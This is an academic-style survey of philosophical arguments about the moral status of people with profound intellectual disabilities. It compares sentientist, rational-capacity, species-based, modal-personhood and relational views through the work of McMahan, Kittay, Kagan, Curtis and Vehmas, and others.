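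In *Mindful Subjects* (1998), the philosopher Licia Carlson complained that philosophers generally discuss people with intellectual disabilities only as moral problems to solve, by asking whether they are persons or have rights. She proposed studying instead how people come to be classified as intellectually disabled and who has the power to classify them. She and Kittay have also criticised comparisons between disabled people and animals as unnecessary and offensive.

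A comparison can be offensive and still accurate, and McMahan relies on such a comparison to argue that people should treat chimpanzees better. Some philosophers try to avoid the offence by defining a group without claiming that any actual person belongs to it. Kittay and others reply that readers will apply the description to real people anyway. Carlson's question about classification is also relevant to whether the comparisons are true. The encyclopedia cites relatives and professionals who noticed more of a person's interests, moods and wishes the longer they spent with someone who had at first seemed unable to communicate. A physician on one of Keller's juries would have had only an hour or two with the baby to notice such things.

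The encyclopedia entry therefore suggests presuming that every human being has full moral status, because people tend to underestimate those with intellectual disabilities and because talking to someone as if she could respond may help her learn to respond. The entry acknowledges that the first reason would no longer apply if tests became accurate enough. Kagan's practical realism has the same weakness.

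### An argument from certainty

Benjamin Curtis and Simo Vehmas hold that people with profound intellectual disabilities have full moral status, but admit that they cannot give a satisfying theory of why. In *A Moorean Argument for the Full Moral Status* (Curtis and Vehmas, 2016), they borrow a strategy from G. E. Moore, who answered sceptics about the external world by holding up his hands. On their reading, Moore was surer that he knew he had hands than of any premise in the sceptics' arguments, so he could reject those arguments without finding the mistake. Curtis and Vehmas are similarly sure that all humans have an equal status, higher than any animal's.

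The logic is sound, because nobody can consistently be more confident that all of a valid argument's premises are true than that its conclusion is. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that McMahan's conclusion is false can be at most 5 per cent sure that his three premises are all true. But by the same rule, a reader who gives each premise an independent 80 per cent chance of being true must give the conclusion at least a 51 per cent chance, and so cannot be 95 per cent sure that it is false. The argument against McMahan therefore works only for people whose confidence in human equality is better founded than their confidence in his premises.

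Roberts objected that the same strategy would let people go on believing in ghosts. Curtis and Vehmas replied in *The Moorean Argument for the Full Moral Status* that evidence about why people hold a belief can undermine it, as optics and psychology undermine belief in ghosts. They think McMahan and Singer offer only theory, not evidence of this kind.

There is some evidence of the kind they ask for. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, suggests that people may rank human pain above animal pain because they find it easier to imagine being another human. He cites a survey of Italian veterinary students in which those who saw animals as useful objects tended to feel less empathy for them. This modest evidence counts only against the belief that humans rank above animals. Someone could give up that belief and still be certain that Sesha is the equal of the blind bus driver.

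Curtis and Vehmas's main example also proves less than they hope. They point out that shoppers would be horrified to find human steaks in a supermarket, whether the meat came from a typical adult or from someone with a profound intellectual disability. But shoppers would be just as horrified if it came from a man who had died peacefully at ninety and left his body to the shop. Their horror does not seem to depend on what the person could lose, so it may be about how people treat the dead.

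### What an intact mind protects

The blind bus driver's capacity to feel good and bad and her powers of thought are both intact, so she has the same moral status whichever of the two it is based on. The moral status of someone with a profound intellectual disability depends on which one matters.

If a threshold of sentience is enough for full moral status, Sesha has that status, because she plainly enjoys things and can be unhappy. Almost every other human being with an intellectual disability has it too. The exceptions are people who are never conscious, such as infants with anencephaly, who are born without most of the brain.

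If full moral status requires self-consciousness or rational choice, it is less certain that all people with intellectual disabilities have it. Many of them work and vote, and they easily meet either requirement. Some people with profound disabilities may not, and it may be impossible to find out. The same problem arises for sentientists who follow DeGrazia and Millum in tying strong rights to a sense of one's life as a continuing story. On their view, Sesha's pain matters, but she may have weaker protection against being sacrificed for others unless she has that sense or another ground for those rights.

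Other philosophers have looked for a capacity that more people share, and the encyclopedia lists proposals such as the capacity to care about things, to communicate with other people, or to give and receive love. Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum propose the capacity to take part in a relationship with someone who is raising you, by copying in a simple way what adults do. A child who stirs an empty pan beside her father would meet this condition. People who cannot copy anything would not meet it, and some animals might. Lowering the requirement to include more people usually includes more animals too.

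On a scalar view, the implications for people with intellectual disabilities depend on what the theorist measures. There is no general reason to think that they feel pain or pleasure less strongly than other people. But if the measure also counted the variety of a person's feelings, such as pride in a career or nostalgia for a place, some people with intellectual disabilities might score lower.

### The same standing as a dog

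A sentientist can include Sesha by setting a low threshold for moral status, but dogs meet it too. Critics say that this makes human beings equal only by giving animals the same standing, which is not what Sesha's mother is asking for.

Lloyd accepts the result. He thinks anyone who ranks people above animals faces a dilemma. If status depends on a being's actual capacities, some people with severe intellectual disabilities rank far below other people. If it depends on something more remote, such as what is typical of the species, it is hard to see why that should matter so much. He thinks giving all sentient animals the same status avoids both problems.

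Lloyd supports this with an example in which a person and a dog each stub a toe. The pains are equally strong, unexpected and immediately forgotten, and Lloyd thinks neither matters more. He argues that people judge a human toothache more important than a mouse's because toothache also stops a person from working or talking to friends. Some people will still feel that the person's toe matters more, and Lloyd concedes that a theory ranking people above animals might treat very small harms as an exception.

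Raising the dog's moral status does not lower Sesha's. A sentientist can also say that people owe Sesha much that they do not owe a dog. Parents do far more for their own children than for their neighbours' without believing that their own have a higher moral status, and citizens may similarly have special duties to one another.

The more serious difficulty is choosing whose life to save. On Cochrane's theory, a stronger interest can prevail even between beings of equal status, and creatures that can plan often have a stronger interest in living. If Sesha looks ahead less than the bus driver does, a doctor who can save only one of them would have a reason to save the driver. The encyclopedia calls this "cold comfort" for people who believe in human equality.

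A sentientist can avoid that result by measuring each individual's loss from death by the good experiences they would otherwise have had. Sesha's next thirty years of music, company and swimming may then be worth as much to her as the driver's next thirty years would be to the driver. A dog would usually lose less, because it has fewer years left. McMahan would object that a future matters less to someone whose mental life is less connected over time. This dispute is about why death is bad, so deciding who has moral status will not settle it.

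People who have permanently lost consciousness are different, because no future experience is at stake for them. Cochrane denies them rights of their own for that reason, but argues that this is less radical than it sounds, since societies already accept that rights to free speech, education or work are of no use to them. In *On 'Modal Personism'*, McMahan goes further. He thinks that each of us is essentially a being capable of consciousness, so a person who permanently loses that capacity no longer exists, though her body may still be alive.

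The interests of relatives and the wider society may not protect such a patient, because she may have outlived everyone who knew her, and society may not care what happens to her. It still seems wrong to use her body for surgical practice. One explanation is that she had wishes about her body while she was conscious, and ignoring them wrongs the person she was. That explanation does not cover an infant who has never been conscious.

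### Belonging to the human species

Curtis and Vehmas point out that being human is the only property of an individual that every human being has and no other animal has. The simplest way to include both Sesha and the unconscious patient is to say that this property matters in itself. *Humanism* (2019) defends a view of this kind. On this view, human beings have rights against us that other animals lack, and people born with severe intellectual disabilities have equal worth.

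Some defenders of the moral importance of species argue that human beings belong to a kind that is rational by nature, and that everyone of that kind deserves the respect that rationality calls for. McMahan objects that facts about some individuals cannot determine how we ought to treat others who lack the relevant feature. He also doubts that a species has this kind of fixed nature, because the earliest humans may have had minds closer to a chimpanzee's than to ours.

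Lloyd offers a counterexample in which gene editing divides humanity into two species, A and B, which cannot interbreed but are otherwise alike. By coincidence, every A child in the next generation has a severe intellectual disability, while only a few B children do. If status depends on what is typical of a species, a disabled B child would have a higher status than an A child with the same condition, which is very hard to accept.

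The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that humans have a strong reason to treat anyone born to human parents as an equal. This avoids Lloyd's counterexample if A and B both descend from humans. But an intelligent Martian would have no such reason, so Sesha would be the bus driver's equal only to other humans.

A third group, including the British philosopher Stephen Mulhall, deny that any such ground is needed. They think the idea of a human being already includes being someone whom we name, mourn and do not eat. On this view, Sesha's disability is a misfortune that might have happened to any of us, and it does not lower her status. This describes well how most people think about one another, but it helps less with disputed cases, since people who share the idea disagree about whether it covers an early embryo.

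### People who could have been persons

In *What's Wrong with Speciesism* (Kagan, 2016), Shelly Kagan argues that people who seem to favour their own species are usually relying on a different idea, which he calls modal personism. He is not confident that it can be adequately defended. A person, in his sense, is someone rational and self-conscious. A modal person is someone who could have been a person, whether or not she is one. Suppose that a baby suffers brain damage and never becomes self-conscious. She could have been a person, but a dog could not, or only if the world had been very different. Kagan thinks this gives her a higher status than a dog with a similar mind.

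Kagan also suggests that modal personhood comes in degrees. Lloyd explains that a girl whose disability comes from a small genetic change came very close to being a person, while turning a dog into a person would take enormous changes. Kagan can therefore give people with severe intellectual disabilities a status near that of typical adults.

DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, doubts that what might have been is relevant to moral status. When a kicker in American football narrowly misses on the last play, his team's supporters may feel the miss more keenly because he could have scored, but the team still gets no points. Similarly, we may deeply regret that an accident prevented a child from becoming a person without having a reason to give her a higher moral status.

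DeGrazia also compares two infants who lack the parts of the brain needed for consciousness, one because of an accident in the womb and the other because of his genes. If people could not have had different genes, only the first infant could have been a person, so only he would have a higher status. That seems absurd, since both are in the same condition. Kagan can reply that a small genetic change would not have produced a different individual, so both infants could have been persons. This is plausible, though McMahan denies it for genes that control brain growth.

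Dogs are a harder case for Kagan's modal personism. DeGrazia and McMahan both imagine a genetic treatment that gradually turns a dog into a person. Once the treatment existed, every ordinary dog could become a person, so modal personism seems to imply that even untreated dogs would gain status, though nothing about them had changed.

McMahan also objects that Kagan's official definition covers only those who could have been persons but no longer can, which excludes a healthy newborn who will become one. An infant with anencephaly would then seem to have a status that the healthy newborn lacks. If Kagan widens the definition to include potential persons, aborting a fetus late in pregnancy might be worse than killing an adult with a severe intellectual disability, because the fetus is closer to being a person. Most people would reject both results. Kagan can give extra weight to the newborn's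 higher actual capacities, but that does not explain why having lost the possibility of becoming a person should count for more than still having it.

In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer replied that Kagan had misread both his argument against speciesism and the principle of equal consideration of interests.

### Being cared for

Kittay bases dignity on relationships. Everyone who survives infancy has received care, because a baby without it soon dies. When people say of an enemy or a homeless man that he too is "some mother's child", they mean that he deserves what any cared-for child deserves. A mother, for Kittay, is anyone who takes responsibility for a dependent person and treats that person's well-being as bound up with their own. On this account, Sesha's dignity does not depend on what she can do.

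Kittay's account has trouble with a baby whom nobody cares for. She says that a baby in a community where no one would have been willing to take it in does not yet have equal dignity, though it may share in the dignity of human beings as a group. This seems wrong, because an abandoned baby who is cold and hungry has as strong a claim to help as anyone. A sentientist can explain that claim without mentioning any relationship. Kittay later avoided the problem in *Why Human Difference is Critical to a Conception of Moral Standing* (2021), where she took a position close to Scanlon's and argued that being born of two human beings, in a condition that supports life, is enough for full moral status.

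Vehmas and Curtis argue in *Profound Intellectual Disability and the Bestowment View of Moral Status* that people with profound intellectual disabilities have full moral status because others take them into the human community and treat them as human. They allow that a typical adult's own capacities also give her full status. They concede that their account does not cover a person with a profound disability who lives outside any human community.

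Relationships may explain duties better than they explain moral status. If Sesha's parents died and her friends forgot her, it would be hard to believe that harming her had become easier to justify. But her parents owed her things that strangers did not, and a relational account explains why.

### The verdicts compared

The table shows how five kinds of theory apply to six people. The rational-capacity view requires self-consciousness or rational choice for full moral status. The relational view is Vehmas and Curtis's.

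| Person | Threshold of sentience | Scalar sentience | Rational capacity | Species | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind adult | Full | Full, or slightly lower if sight adds to sentience | Full | Full | Full |
| Paralysed adult | Full | Full, or slightly lower if bodily feeling adds to it | Full | Full | Full |
| Locked-in patient | Full | Full, on the same condition | Full | Full | Full |
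| Person who cannot feel pain | Full | Lower if the capacity to suffer counts | Full | Full | Full |
| Person with a profound intellectual disability | Full | Depends on whether variety of feeling counts | Probably lower | Full | Full if others include her |
| Permanently unconscious person | None | None | None | Full | Full if others include her |

The blind adult, the paralysed adult and the locked-in patient keep full status in every column except perhaps the scalar one, so their cases do not help in choosing among the other theories. The case of a person with a profound intellectual disability is a much better test. Someone who is certain that Sesha is the bus driver's equal must either reject the rational-capacity view or hold that rationality is sufficient but not necessary for full status.

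A dog would have full status in the first column and a lower status in the species column. Under the relational view, its status would depend on whether a community can take in a dog, and many families believe they have done so. Someone who is also certain that people rank above dogs will prefer the species view or the relational one, but then has to explain why birth or belonging should matter so much more than what a dog can feel. A sentientist who uses a threshold must instead explain to Sesha's mother why equal status with a dog is no insult. The sentientist's best answer is that it takes nothing from Sesha, and that people still owe her everything they owe a daughter, a patient and a fellow citizen.
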